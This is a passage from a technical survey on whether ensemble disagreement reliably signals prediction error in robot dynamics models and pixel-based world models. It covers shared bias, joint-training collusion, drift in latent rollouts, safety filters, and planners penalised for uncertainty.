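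Abbas and colleagues also tried using the variance between five networks as the warning of model error. With 4 hidden units per network, the agent initially did about as well as before, but its performance consistently collapsed later in training. They presume that the networks had converged on similar, incorrect parameters. If so, further training made the warning worse because it removed the networks' disagreement but not their error.

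In a final experiment, they trained 20 such networks, each with a variance output, and tracked how strongly the variance between the networks, the learned variance, and the total variance correlated with the true squared error. As training went on, the correlation weakened for the variance between the networks and strengthened for the learned variance. The total variance, which adds the two as in $\sigma_*^2$ above, correlated best throughout.

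Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend combining learned variance with ensemble disagreement. Learned variance can reveal model inadequacy where there are data, and disagreement can reveal where data are lacking and the variance output has nothing to fit. The argument is convincing, but the last experiment tests only half of it, because it used transitions the agent had already stored for training, which favours learned variance. Acrobot is also deterministic, and the advantage of including learned variance would probably shrink on a robot with noisy sensors, as with MOPO's score.

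A network with 4 hidden units is tiny, and Abbas and colleagues say that networks of reasonable size can easily represent Acrobot. In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, which used normal-sized networks, disagreement alone ranked errors almost as well as the total variance, so model inadequacy was probably a small part of the error. Researchers who use disagreement alone still have to assume that model inadequacy is small. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) states that agreement indicates an accurate model only if the model has enough capacity to represent the dynamics.

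### More members, or different ones

To see whether training more networks helps, suppose the shared bias in a predicted stopping distance is 10 cm and the seeds add a standard deviation of 20 cm, so $b^2=0.01$ and $v=0.04$ in square metres. The formulas above then give the following averages.

| Members | Disagreement (variance) | Squared error of the mean | Share of the error due to bias |
|---|---|---|---|
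| 1 | none | 0.050 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 56% |
| 20 | 0.038 | 0.012 | 83% |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 96% |

A larger ensemble predicts better and gives a steadier estimate of $v$. But averaging removes only the errors that members don't share, so as the ensemble grows, shared errors make up a larger fraction of the remaining error, and disagreement can't detect them.

If members share a trunk, their random errors are also correlated. The general formula, which *Dynamic Optimizations of LLM Ensembles with Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) applies to language models, then includes a covariance term that adding members doesn't average away. Training entirely separate networks addresses the correlation caused by a shared trunk but takes more computation. It doesn't address shared errors caused by missing data, a common loss or an unobserved variable.

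Randomised prior functions address extrapolation. As Abbas and colleagues describe the method, each member's prediction is the sum of a trainable network and another network whose random weights never change:

$$\mu_m(x)=f_m(x)+g_m(x).$$

Near the data, training makes $f_m$ compensate for the fixed function $g_m$. Elsewhere, training doesn't enforce this compensation, so each member extrapolates with its own random curve. In the braking example, the predictions at 2 m/s would be more likely to scatter instead of all falling half a metre short. For linear models with Gaussian noise, the method is equivalent to exact Bayesian inference.

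However, the amount of scatter depends on the random functions the engineer chose, not on how braking works. A high score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the prediction is bad, and neither does a low data density. Randomised priors also can't be expected to reveal model inadequacy where data are plentiful. In the test with 5,000 points, they missed the small networks' errors with and without bootstrapping.

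Krogh and Vedelsby suggested mixing networks of different shapes, or different kinds of predictor. This could work well if the members extrapolate differently. If one member of the braking ensemble used the formula from physics, it would predict 2.0 m at 2 m/s while the networks predicted around 1.5 m, and the disagreement would reveal the error. SUMO's success is some evidence for this approach, since SUMO works in part by comparing a network's prediction with the nearest recorded outcome.

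Mixing network architectures seems to help less. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) built over 1,000 mixed ensembles from 31 architectures for one image classification task and 92 for another. When their members performed equally well on average, mixed ensembles were slightly more accurate than single-architecture ensembles. Using better networks helped far more, even though the best networks made very similar predictions. Networks that learn a task well from the same data apparently also share many of their remaining errors.

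*Wrong Together* (2026) gives similar evidence from models that simulate human users. An ensemble with only one model from each pretraining family detected bad estimates about as well (area under the ROC curve of 0.88) as the full ensemble (0.87).

One can also train each member on different data. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five networks on a square wave with 200 examples, withholding a different 40 from each. The ensemble's error was the same as when every network used all 200. In other set-ups, withholding examples sometimes raised the error and sometimes lowered it. The withheld examples also provided an estimate of each network's error.

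### Rewarding the members for disagreeing

According to the ambiguity decomposition, the ensemble's error falls if disagreement rises while the members' average error stays the same. That suggests training the members together with the loss

$$\text{members' average error}-\beta\times\text{disagreement}.$$

With $\beta=0$, this is ordinary separate training, and with $\beta=1$, it is exactly the error of the ensemble mean, the quantity we want to minimise.

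Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, showed why training ensemble members jointly works badly. Suppose two members both predict that the robot will roll 2.0 m. If one changes its prediction to 1.5 m and the other to 2.5 m, the mean stays at 2.0 m and the standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.5 m, but the ensemble contains no more information about the ramp than before. Joint training can produce such offsets because they cancel in the mean.

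On four regression datasets, disagreement rose steeply as $\beta$ approached 1, often well above the ensemble's squared error. Subtracting a constant offset from each member's predictions removed around half of this disagreement. With $\beta$ near 1, randomly dropping some members also increased the error much more than it did after separate training, as one would expect if the members' errors had been cancelling each other. On ImageNet, an ensemble of five networks classified 68.1% of test images correctly after separate training and 62.7% after joint training.

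Artificial disagreement from a constant offset between ensemble members is useless as a warning signal. It raises the disagreement score even where the prediction is right, so it distorts the scale without helping to locate errors.

Abe and colleagues tested milder versions of the idea by training 574 ensembles of image classifiers with four rewards or penalties for disagreement. With small networks, rewarding disagreement improved accuracy in 73% of 86 cases. With large networks, it reduced accuracy in 61% of 134 cases and made no significant difference in another 29%. On ImageNet, the strongest reward lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 70.2%. Penalising disagreement was usually harmless for large networks.

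They attribute this to where the additional disagreement appears. Large classifiers are right about most images, and a reward for disagreement also affects those correct predictions. To be harmless, the reward would have to act only on the wrong predictions, and a training method that could do that would already be a perfect error detector. The same difficulty applies to a robot's dynamics model. Its errors on the training data are known, but nobody knows in advance which of its predictions in unfamiliar places will be wrong.

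These accuracy results don't transfer directly to dynamics models. In regression, one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate, and Abe and colleagues found that large networks trained with squared error could benefit from being rewarded for disagreement. But they tested this on image classification, so the regression experiments of Jeffares and colleagues are closer to dynamics models. Neither group measured whether rewarding disagreement makes it better at detecting errors, which could in principle happen even if predictions became slightly worse.

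### Larger networks may disagree less

Only a model with more capacity can fully fix model inadequacy. But larger networks may also disagree less with each other, even where they are still wrong.

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) begins with an ensemble in which each member is the average of a group of networks. If the variance between single networks is $v$, the variance between averages of $K$ networks is $v/K$. Averaging therefore reduces the disagreement between members, even though the networks within each group still disagree. In a small regression problem with four training points, the disagreement between ten groups shrank towards zero as Kirsch increased the group size from 1 to 64 networks, even far from the data.

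Kirsch suggests that a wide network behaves somewhat like such a group because its layers average over many units. To test this, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks of increasing width to recognise handwritten digits. Accuracy stayed about the same as width increased, but disagreement, measured as mutual information, fell for both digits and unfamiliar images. Kirsch also found ten different sub-networks inside a single wide network that disagreed almost as much as the members of a normal ensemble. Kirsch acknowledges that these results fit the explanation but don't prove it.

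Lower disagreement did not always mean worse detection. As the digit networks got wider, their disagreement fell, but the area under the ROC curve for detecting pictures of clothing rose slightly. That measure depends on how disagreement ranks the inputs, not on its size. Earlier work by Fellaji and Pennerath, which Kirsch cites, found significantly worse detection on CIFAR-10 photographs as disagreement fell.

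Most of this evidence comes from classifiers, and lower disagreement may be justified when wider dynamics models fit better. Still, an engineer who replaces a robot's networks with wider ones shouldn't keep the old alarm threshold. If disagreement falls by half but error falls by only a tenth, the old threshold will miss errors it used to catch.

### When disagreement is informative, and how to check

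Disagreement can still rank errors well despite a shared bias. In the formula $b^2+v/M$, it does so if the bias is small compared with $v/M$. It can also do so when the bias is large, provided that $b^2$ and $v$ rise and fall together. This is plausible where the main problem is a lack of data, because sparse data make the members' predictions differ more and their average prediction less accurate. It would explain how disagreement can rank the errors of simulated robots well and still underestimate their size.

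Krogh and Vedelsby found a strong but imperfect correlation between error and disagreement in networks trained to fit a square wave. They also used disagreement to choose training data, repeatedly adding the input, out of 800 random ones, on which five networks disagreed most. These ensembles made significantly smaller errors than ensembles trained on randomly chosen examples.

A shared bias also matters less for comparisons. If the robot's models underestimate every stopping distance by 20 cm, they still correctly predict which of two braking commands stops the robot in a shorter distance. In *Wrong Together*, disagreement detected errors in estimated differences better than errors in absolute levels, with an area under the ROC curve 0.16 higher. However, a robot approaching a staircase needs the absolute stopping distance. And if the bias differs between plans, a planner may favor the plans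 that the models overrate.

An engineer can estimate the shared part of the error on held-out data. Let $e_m=\mu_m-y$ be member $m$'s error, with its sign. Errors that differ randomly between members cancel when one multiplies the errors of two different members and averages over all pairs:

$$\hat b^2=\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{j\ne k}e_j\,e_k .$$

In the ramp example, the errors are −1.0, −0.9 and −1.1 m. The average product of two members' errors is 0.997 and the average squared error is 1.007, so 99% of the members' error is shared. In the earlier fast-corner example, the five members predicted 0.2, 0.9, 1.4, 2.0 and 0.5 m/s. If the real speed was 1.3 m/s, the average product is −0.01 and the average squared error is 0.50, so there is no sign of a shared error. A single state gives a very noisy estimate, so the engineer should average over many held-out transitions. Randomness in the outcome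 also counts as shared error, because it is the same for all members. Repeating the same manoeuvre and averaging the outcomes reduces this problem.

The choice of held-out data matters more than the formula. Randomly chosen transitions resemble the training data, so testing on them shows little about how well the ensemble extrapolates. For a better test, the engineer holds out all the data from one condition, such as stops on gravel or trips with more than 10 kg, trains the ensemble on the rest, and measures its errors on the held-out data. The engineer then repeats this for other conditions and checks whether disagreement rises wherever the shared error does.

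It also helps to vary how unusual the held-out cases are. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* varied the starting situation and the later actions separately for models that predict image features. Disagreement tracked error less closely as either became less like the training data. Adding a score for how close each case was to the training data improved the overall ranking.

If the shared error is stable across conditions, the engineer may be able to correct it. *Wrong Together* found that 58% of the variance in its simulators' errors was shared between them, and that 65% of this shared variance was the same in every country. Estimating each question's bias in seven countries and subtracting it in other countries reduced the average error there from 0.194 to 0.129. A control that used offsets taken from unrelated questions raised the error to 0.246. The robot's engineer could run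 the same test by estimating the shared braking error on some floors and subtracting it on others.

Such a test covers only recorded conditions. If the robot has never driven on a wet floor, the engineer has no wet-floor data to hold out. Good results on gravel and heavy loads would give more reason to trust disagreement as a sign of model error in similarly unusual conditions, but they wouldn't show that the members will disagree the first time the robot drives on a wet floor.

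## Does disagreement work in world models trained from pixels?

In most of the experiments so far, the dynamics model received the robot's state as a short list of positions, angles and speeds. A hospital robot with only a camera must infer these from images, and a single frame doesn't show how fast the robot is moving. A world model learns a latent state for this purpose. Researchers measure disagreement on latent states much as they do on physical ones, but latent states create new ways for an ensemble's members to agree on a wrong prediction.

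### How Dreamer imagines

Dreamer, the family of agents to which DreamerV3 belongs, uses a recurrent state-space model (RSSM). With $o_t$ for the camera image and $z_t$ for the latent state, its parts are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{encoder:}\quad & e_t=\mathrm{enc}(o_t)\\
\text{corrected state:}\quad & z_t\sim q(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1},e_t)\\
\text{imagined state:}\quad & z_t\sim p(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1})\\
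\text{decoder:}\quad & o_t\sim p(o_t\mid z_t)\\
\text{reward head:}\quad & r_t\sim p(r_t\mid z_t).
\end{aligned}$$

The latent state has a recurrent part, which summarizes the past, and a random part, which represents what that summary doesn't determine. The encoder turns an image into an embedding $e_t$, a list of features.

While the robot drives, the model uses each new camera frame to correct its latent state. If the model expected a doorway on the left and the frame shows it on the right, the corrected state can reflect this. Imagined rollouts have no frames, so the model samples each state from the transition $p$ and feeds it back in to predict the next, and nothing corrects its errors. Dreamer trains its policy on these rollouts, each of which starts from a corrected state.

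At each step, training minimises

$$-\log p(o_t\mid z_t)-\log p(r_t\mid z_t)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1},e_t)\,\big\|\,p(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big].$$

The first two terms force the latent state to contain enough information to reconstruct the image and the reward. The last term trains the transition to predict the corrected state without using the image. It also pulls the corrected states towards ones the transition can predict. The faint shine of a wet floor covers few pixels and is hard to predict, so a model may get a lower loss by leaving it out of the latent state.

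### Five small predictors beside one world model

Five complete world models would have different latent spaces, so their latent states could not be compared directly. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) avoided this in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* by training one world model and five small networks that each predict the embedding of the next image from the latent state and action. The score is the variance of the five predictions, the simplest of the disagreement scores described earlier.

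The Plan2Explore agent first explored without any task, using ensemble disagreement as its reward. It could compute disagreement on futures predicted by its model, so it could seek out places where it expected disagreement, whereas earlier curiosity methods recognised a new place only after reaching it. The agent then received a reward function and trained a policy inside the model it had learned. On 20 simulated control tasks with images as the only input, it outperformed earlier exploration methods and nearly matched a Dreamer agent that had received the reward throughout training.

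Disagreement clearly led the agent to useful data, but exploration is an easier test than detecting model error. It only requires disagreement to be high in unfamiliar places and to fall once the agent has collected data there.

Later systems changed what the small networks predict. In *InDRiVE*, a 2025 method for exploring simulated roads, the networks predict the probabilities of the next state's discrete categories. Training these networks does not change the world model. If it did, the system could reduce disagreement by reshaping the latent space without learning anything about the road.

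In PETS, the ensemble members generate the rollout, so their disagreement is about the predictions that make it up. Plan2Explore generates the rollout with a separate transition network, so its five small ensemble networks can agree with each other at a state where the transition network is wrong.

### What the latent state can hide

Suppose the hospital robot has seen only dry floors, and its encoder maps an image of a wet floor to the same latent state as an image of a dry one. As with output heads that share a trunk, all the predictors then receive the same misleading input, so they disagree no more than they would on a dry floor.

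A model can also start from an unfamiliar situation and predict a familiar one. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car, seen from above, that has to avoid two forbidden regions. The training data never showed the car entering either region. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into one, the predicted car suddenly jumped to a safe place. A detector that checks only whether the predicted latent state is familiar would miss this error. Seo and colleagues therefore compute disagreement from the latent state and action that lead to the predicted state. This can catch the jump unless the encoder has already made the starting state look familiar.

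Another problem is that distance in latent space need not match physical distance. Suppose an action should increase each of 100 latent features by one unit. The model predicts 99 of these changes exactly, but it predicts a decrease of two units in the feature that encodes the robot's distance from the stairs. The cosine between the predicted and real changes is still 0.96, where 1 means identical directions. Disagreement summed over all the features can be just as insensitive to the one that matters.

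*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* found an extreme case in three training runs of LeWorldModel, a world model that learns from video without rewards. The paper examined how changing an action in the half-cheetah task affected torso speed five steps later. The overall predicted change in the features had a cosine of 0.85 to 0.89 with the real one. But the part related to torso speed was nearly at right angles to the real change and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large, so predicting no effect on speed would have been more accurate. Five predictors of another type didn't show such severe errors on the same task, and only one of three LeWorldModel runs did on a second task.

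Accurate reward predictions don't rule out such errors either. The same study compared five sizes of TD-MPC2, a world model trained with rewards. Models with larger errors in the physical variables tended to have lower returns (rank correlation −0.90), while the error in predicted reward stayed small and almost constant. The comparison covers only five models from a single training recipe, so it is little evidence for a general rule.

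The last problem is that the predictors learn from the encoder's output. Low disagreement means that they predict this output similarly, which is useful only to the extent that the output reflects the world.

### A model that ignores the steering

Recordings without accidents can create a related blind spot. A careful driver always turns away from obstacles, so the recordings contain many states near them but few different actions in those states. In *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on collision-free trajectories of a simulated car. Near the obstacle, the model's predictions hardly depended on the steering. If the car steered straight at the obstacle, the model predicted an outcome close to the safe ones in its training data, and a score based on that prediction stayed low.

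They prove when this happens. Start from a recorded action for which the prediction error is $\varepsilon_0$. Suppose that changing the action by $d$ moves the real next latent state by at least $md$, but moves the predicted one by at most $L_Fd$, with $L_F<m$. By the triangle inequality, the error is at least

$$(m-L_F)\,d-\varepsilon_0 .$$

If the warning score changes by at most $K$ per unit of predicted latent change, an action change of size $d$ raises it by at most $KL_Fd$. With $m=1$, $L_F=0.1$, $\varepsilon_0=0.05$ and $K=1$, an action change of 1 produces an error of at least 0.85 but raises the score by at most 0.1. A threshold 0.2 above the starting score would miss this error.

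The proof applies to scores computed from the predicted state, such as nearest-neighbour distance in latent space. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, ensemble disagreement reacted more strongly on average, but for some states it fell as the steering moved further from the recorded commands. They attribute this to a bias shared by the ensemble members. To address it, they add a training term that penalises the model when its prediction depends too little on the action, and they apply it only where data are plentiful. The term makes the model respond to the steering but doesn't ensure the response is right.

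### Imagined rollouts that drift back to the familiar

Berger and colleagues ran the most direct test of latent disagreement over long rollouts. They trained agents from images on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, making a cheetah run, hopping on one leg and running on two. Each task had five training runs of a million steps. They tested the original RSSM, whose random part is Gaussian, and the version with discrete categories that later Dreamer agents use. They measured disagreement among an ensemble of five one-step predictors.

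To compare latent states with physical ones, they added a decoder for the body's joint angles and positions, which made almost no difference to the agents' performance. From earlier rollouts in each run, they selected the ten states with the lowest disagreement as familiar starting points and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar ones. The model then ran ten rollouts of 50 steps from each, with the policy choosing the actions. They replayed those actions in the simulator to get the true body positions.

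| Start | Physical error, corrected by images | Physical error, imagined | Disagreement, imagined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Stays low | Grows | Stays low |
| Unfamiliar | Starts high, then falls | Grows | Starts high, then quickly falls to the familiar level |

In both versions of the RSSM, disagreement detected the unfamiliar starting states. But within a few steps it no longer distinguished the rollouts that began in them from the others, although their physical error kept growing.

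Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor, a region that the model's transitions lead to from many different starting points. If the hospital robot skidded sideways in an imagined trajectory, for instance, the next few imagined states might show it driving normally again. The predictors were trained on plenty of normal driving, so their predictions would agree, even though the real robot might be stuck against a wall.

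Models with a low-dimensional physical state tend to behave differently. When Berger and colleagues started the Infoprop ensemble from unfamiliar half-cheetah states, its predictions became unstable and disagreement was high. One-step disagreement doesn't measure accumulated error, but in these models a large accumulated error often takes the rollout to unfamiliar states, where the members disagree. An RSSM that returns to familiar states doesn't provide this indirect warning.

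The evidence for the attractor is weaker than the evidence that disagreement can fail to track error, and consists mainly of two-dimensional projections of the latent space from the best run on each task. Berger and colleagues call this analysis qualitative and its findings observations, not definitive results. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* offers partial support from predictors that work on features of DINOv2, a pretrained image network. Their imagined outcomes were less spread out than the real ones and moved towards the training data, away from the real trajectories. But the study's prespecified combined test for an attractor did not succeed.

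Selection may also explain part of the fall in disagreement. States chosen for their extremely high disagreement tend to be followed by states with less extreme values, even without an attractor. This objection does not apply to the familiar starting points, since error grew there while disagreement stayed flat. Because the experiment used disagreement to define what counted as unfamiliar, it could not include unfamiliar images that the encoder had mapped to familiar latent states.

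Berger and colleagues also compared predicted rewards with the rewards the simulator gave for the same actions, using 1,000 starting states in each training run. The predictions were accurate when images corrected the latent state and systematically too high when they didn't. They think this is probably because a trained agent does well in the familiar regions, so a rollout that drifts there collects rewards the real agent would not get. Model exploitation probably contributes too, since the policy was trained to maximise reward in the same model. Under either explanation, low disagreement would not be a reason to trust the predicted return.

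They suspect the cause lies in how the RSSM learns its latent states and doubt that a better uncertainty estimate alone could fix it. Their experiments left out several of the other changes in DreamerV2 and DreamerV3, so the full agents may behave somewhat differently.

Liu, Peng and colleagues report an apparently opposite result in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (2026). In their DreamerV3-based agent, average disagreement rose with the depth of the imagined rollout on all four benchmarks. But the agent received a bonus for disagreement, so its policy sought out states where the predictors disagreed, which could counteract a drift to familiar states. Their predictors also had a different target, the next image's embedding, which worked better for them than predicting either part of the latent state. A rising average also doesn't show whether disagreement rises as fast as the error.

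### Policy actions and random actions

The rank correlations mentioned earlier from *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* come from the five predictors on DINOv2 features. The correlation was 0.68 under the task policy and 0.03 under random actions (95% interval −0.029 to 0.080), so disagreement was close to useless in the random-action case.

This is a concern for planners that start by sampling random action sequences and refine the best ones, because their first candidates may resemble the random actions more than the policy's. All five predictors shared a frozen encoder, and the study measured their error in that encoder's features, so even the result of 0.68 doesn't test whether the encoder misses something.

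An obvious remedy is to add a measure of how far the predicted features are from the training data. The study gave this distance and the percentile of disagreement equal weight. The rank correlation rose by 0.024 for the predictors used to develop the score. The study then applied the same formula to three new training runs each of TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel. The table gives rank correlations with the error at the end of the rollout.

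| Score | TD-MPC2 | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0.776 | 0.417 |
| Disagreement and distance, equally weighted | 0.756 | 0.388 |
| Distance alone | 0.521 | 0.140 |

The combined score was slightly but reliably worse than disagreement alone for both models. It weighted its parts equally, which makes little sense when one is much less informative. Weights fitted to each model might work better, but fitting them requires trajectories with known errors, and the weights might not transfer to the next model. The study recommends using disagreement by default and adding a distance term only after testing it on the model in question.

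### A safety filter that avoids uncertainty

Despite these problems, several recent systems use latent disagreement to control what a robot does. One of them, UNISafe by Seo and colleagues, builds on a method that computes the states from which a robot can still avoid failure. A classifier $\ell(z)$ in the world model is negative when the latent state $z$ shows a failure, such as a toppled tower. From this classifier, the method learns a value $V(z)$, which measures how close the robot will come to failure from $z$ even if it acts as safely as possible. When an action would lead to a state whose value is too low, UNISafe replaces the action with a safer one.

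UNISafe also treats high uncertainty as a failure. It adds the ensemble's disagreement $u$ to the latent state and replaces the classifier with

$$\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\},\qquad\kappa>0,$$

which is negative if the model predicts a failure or if $u$ exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$. The learned value takes future steps into account, so the robot can turn back before it reaches a state from which every action leads to high disagreement. The disagreement score is the Jensen–Rényi divergence.

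They set the threshold on held-out recordings so that a chosen share of familiar transitions passes. Because they had no examples of unfamiliar transitions, they could limit false alarms but not missed detections. They report that in three vision-based tasks, in simulation and with a real robot arm, the filter detected risks in advance and steered the robot towards safe, familiar actions. In one test, a person remotely operated the arm to play Jenga, where any reasonable set of recordings would lack most ways of toppling the tower.

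Yu and colleagues later used the same kind of filter on a task in which an arm pulls the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. In 1,000 trials, the robot failed 24.3% of the time without a filter and 19.6% with one, a reduction of only about a fifth. When they trained the world model to respond more strongly to actions, the failure rate with the filter fell to 15.0%.

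They also compared disagreement with two scores based on the training data, the nearest-neighbour distance and a score from a flow-matching model (a relative of the normalising flow). A controller proposed random steering commands, and the filter had to keep the vehicle from hitting an obstacle. The table gives the share of safe trajectories, from 200 trials in simulation and 50 on a real robot.

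| Score | Simulated car, ordinary model | Simulated car, action-sensitive model | Real robot, ordinary model | Real robot, action-sensitive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 60% | 80% | 24% | 38% |
| Flow matching | 91% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 38% | 44% | 15% | 75% |

The simulated car is the fairer comparison because all three scores checked one step at a time, and disagreement did worst there. On the real robot, disagreement controlled a filter that looked many steps ahead, while the other two scores still checked one step at a time.

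This could still be consistent with the finding that disagreement beats distance from the data. A one-step filter has to compare different actions in the same state, and a score that does this poorly can still have a high rank correlation over many states. This is similar to the earlier distinction between recognising a hard trip and recognising the dangerous moment within it. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* also did not include flow matching among its scores.

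### Discarding imagined rollouts

Liu and colleagues use disagreement to decide which imagined rollouts the policy learns from. They keep a running mean and standard deviation of disagreement for each rollout depth, and they count a state as risky when its disagreement is more than two standard deviations above the mean for its depth. They discard a rollout when at least a quarter of its states are risky. Their agent also receives the exploration bonus.

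In a simulated motorway task, the agent drove an average of 502 metres and earned a reward of 476, compared with 391 metres and 375 for DreamerV3. On six control tasks, its average score was 608, compared with 457 for DreamerV3. Filtering alone also improved on DreamerV3, so the exploration bonus doesn't explain the whole gain. DreamerV3 was known to struggle on many of the test tasks, so the gain is probably larger than it would be on others.

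Crash intensity was 25% higher than with DreamerV3, roughly in line with the 28% longer distance driven, so the higher reward did not come with safer driving.

The filter's threshold is relative, so it detects only rollouts that are unusually uncertain for their depth. If disagreement at some depth were normally distributed, the filter would flag about 2% of the states there, whether the model was good or bad. It would miss an error that affects all rollouts equally, because the error would raise the mean along with every score. It would also pass a rollout that had drifted back to a familiar region.

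### A novelty check during planning

Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, replaced the ensemble with a variational autoencoder. They added it to DINO-WM, a world model that predicts DINOv2 features and plans by comparing the predicted final state with an image of the goal. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct the latent states in the training data. If $y_i$ is its reconstruction of the predicted state $z_i$ and $z_g$ is the goal state, the cost of a plan with $T$ actions is

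$$\mathrm{MSE}(z_{T+1},z_g)+w\sum_{i=2}^{T+1}\mathrm{MSE}(y_i,z_i),$$

where MSE is the mean squared error and $w$ sets how strongly the planner avoids unfamiliar states.

In simulation, a robot arm had to push small particles, push a rope or move a cloth into a target shape. The check reduced the average distance between the final and target arrangements by 7% for the particles, 27% for the rope and 42% for the cloth. Each average covers only five scenes, and these results use the best of four weights for each task. The best weight was 0.125 for the rope and 0.25 for the cloth, while 0.125 made the particle task worse than having no check. But every weight tested helped with the rope and the cloth, so the benefit there is probably real.

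The check uses only the predicted states, so it can fail as in Seo and colleagues' car example. If the model wrongly predicts a familiar arrangement of the rope, the autoencoder can reconstruct it well and the plan gets no penalty. The general weaknesses of density as a sign of model error also apply here.

### Confidence in generated video

Some newer world models predict whole video frames. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) trains a single model, rather than several, to output its confidence along with the video. Its method, C3, gives a separate confidence for each small patch of every frame, so confidence can be low for the gripper and high for the table. On two large sets of robot recordings, Bridge and DROID, the paper reports calibrated confidence within the training distribution and effective detection of unfamiliar situations.

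The second claim needs more caution than the first. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) points out that such methods guarantee calibration only within the training distribution. A confidence output is itself a learned prediction, so it can extrapolate badly on the same inputs as the video prediction.

*How Confident are Video Models?* (2025) estimates uncertainty for models that generate video from text, without access to their internal workings. It also provides about 40,000 videos for comparing such methods. It measures calibration by the rank correlation between uncertainty and accuracy, which tests whether higher uncertainty goes with lower accuracy but not whether the uncertainty values are the right size.

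C3 learns to estimate its confidence from examples with known accuracy. *MEND* (2026) needs no such labels. It computes a latent world model's confidence from the predicted latent state itself, using a density-based criterion, then adjusts that state to increase the confidence and try to correct the prediction. For the hospital robot, this could turn an impossible image of a corridor into a plausible one. But if the robot has started to skid, moving the prediction towards familiar states could replace the skid with normal driving, so the corrected predictions have to be checked against what the robot actually does.

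*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) works on the training data instead. It trains a model with 350 million parameters on about 20 million frames from 200 control tasks, then continues training with a sampling scheme that accounts for how well the data cover different situations. It also collects targeted new data for both familiar and new tasks. These changes can remove errors caused by too few examples in the data, whereas a confidence score can only flag them.

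## What happens when a planner is penalised for disagreement?

Many methods penalise ensemble disagreement in the objective, which steers the optimiser away from states where disagreement is high. This changes which states the agent visits, and therefore which of the model's errors matter.

### Subtracting from the reward or ending the episode

*MOPO* makes uncertainty part of the reward. It trains seven probabilistic networks on the recorded transitions and keeps the five with the lowest error on held-out data. It then repeats three steps:

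1. Start from a recorded state, let the current policy choose the actions, and let a randomly chosen network predict each next state and reward.
2. Replace each predicted reward $\hat r$ with
$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$
where $u$ is the uncertainty score and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts.
3. Train the policy on a mixture of 5% recorded and 95% imagined transitions.

MOPO sets $u$ to the largest predicted standard deviation, but the algorithm works the same way with disagreement. On the D4RL benchmark, the rollouts were one or five steps long and $\lambda$ lay between 0.5 and 5. The researchers tried several settings for each dataset and reported the one whose policy did best in the simulator, but an engineer who has only recordings can't choose $\lambda$ that way.

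*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) ends the imagined episode instead. It trains four networks and computes the largest pairwise distance between their predictions. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the agent enters an artificial state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step. The discounted sum of these rewards is $-\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, which is −100 for $\kappa=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$. Frauenknecht and colleagues also use a threshold to end the rollout, but theirs only stops the model from producing more data, whereas MOReL's halting rule teaches the policy to avoid regions where the networks disagree.

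The two rules can lead the planner to choose different routes. Suppose a shortcut gains the hospital robot 2 units of reward but includes three steps with a disagreement of 0.5 each. With $\lambda=1$, the penalty is 1.5, so the robot still gains by taking the shortcut. With a halting threshold of 0.4, the first of those steps ends the episode. Another shortcut gains the same 2 units over ten steps with a disagreement of 0.39 each. The reward penalty is 3.9, which exceeds the gain, but the halting rule allows the shortcut because every step is below the threshold.

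### Two false shortcuts

Suppose the hospital robot's usual route to the pharmacy takes 60 seconds, and its model predicts 45 seconds for each of two shortcuts. The robot would actually hit a wall on either one. The first shortcut takes a corner faster than the robot has ever driven it, and the ensemble members disagree about the outcome. The second goes down a ramp, and the members agree because their shared trunk discards the robot's tilt, as in the earlier ramp example.

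Without a penalty, the two shortcuts look equally good, and the planner might choose each half the time. If we add a penalty of one second per unit of disagreement, and the disagreement adds up to 20 units for the corner and 2 for each of the other routes, the penalised times are 65 seconds for the corner, 47 for the ramp and 62 for the usual route. The planner then takes the ramp every time. The penalty stops it from making one of the two errors, but the robot crashes as often as before. Raising $\lambda$ doesn't help, because disagreement is no higher on the ramp than on the usual route.

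With many candidate plans, this selection effect can make a good detector nearly useless. Suppose a planner compares 512 plans, and 5% of them look better than every sound plan only because of a model error. Disagreement flags 90% of these false plans and 5% of the sound ones. Of the plans it doesn't flag, 99.4% are sound, but an average of 2.6 false plans per decision go unflagged. If the misses are independent, at least one false plan goes unflagged in 92% of decisions, and the planner chooses a false plan because it looks better than every sound one.

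Real misses are correlated, because many candidate plans are variations on each other. If all the false plans in a decision rely on the same model error, disagreement will flag either all or none of them, and the planner will choose a false plan in only 10% of decisions. The true rate depends on how many separate errors the planner can reach, so a more thorough search raises it.

A correlation measured on ordinary data therefore overstates how reliable the signal will be on the plans a penalised planner chooses. Lu and colleagues and Qiao and colleagues tested exploitative policies, but they trained those policies without a penalty, so their results don't show how reliable the signal is under one. To find out, an engineer would have to run the planner with the penalty on, measure the model's errors on the plans it selects, and repeat the test after changing $\lambda$.

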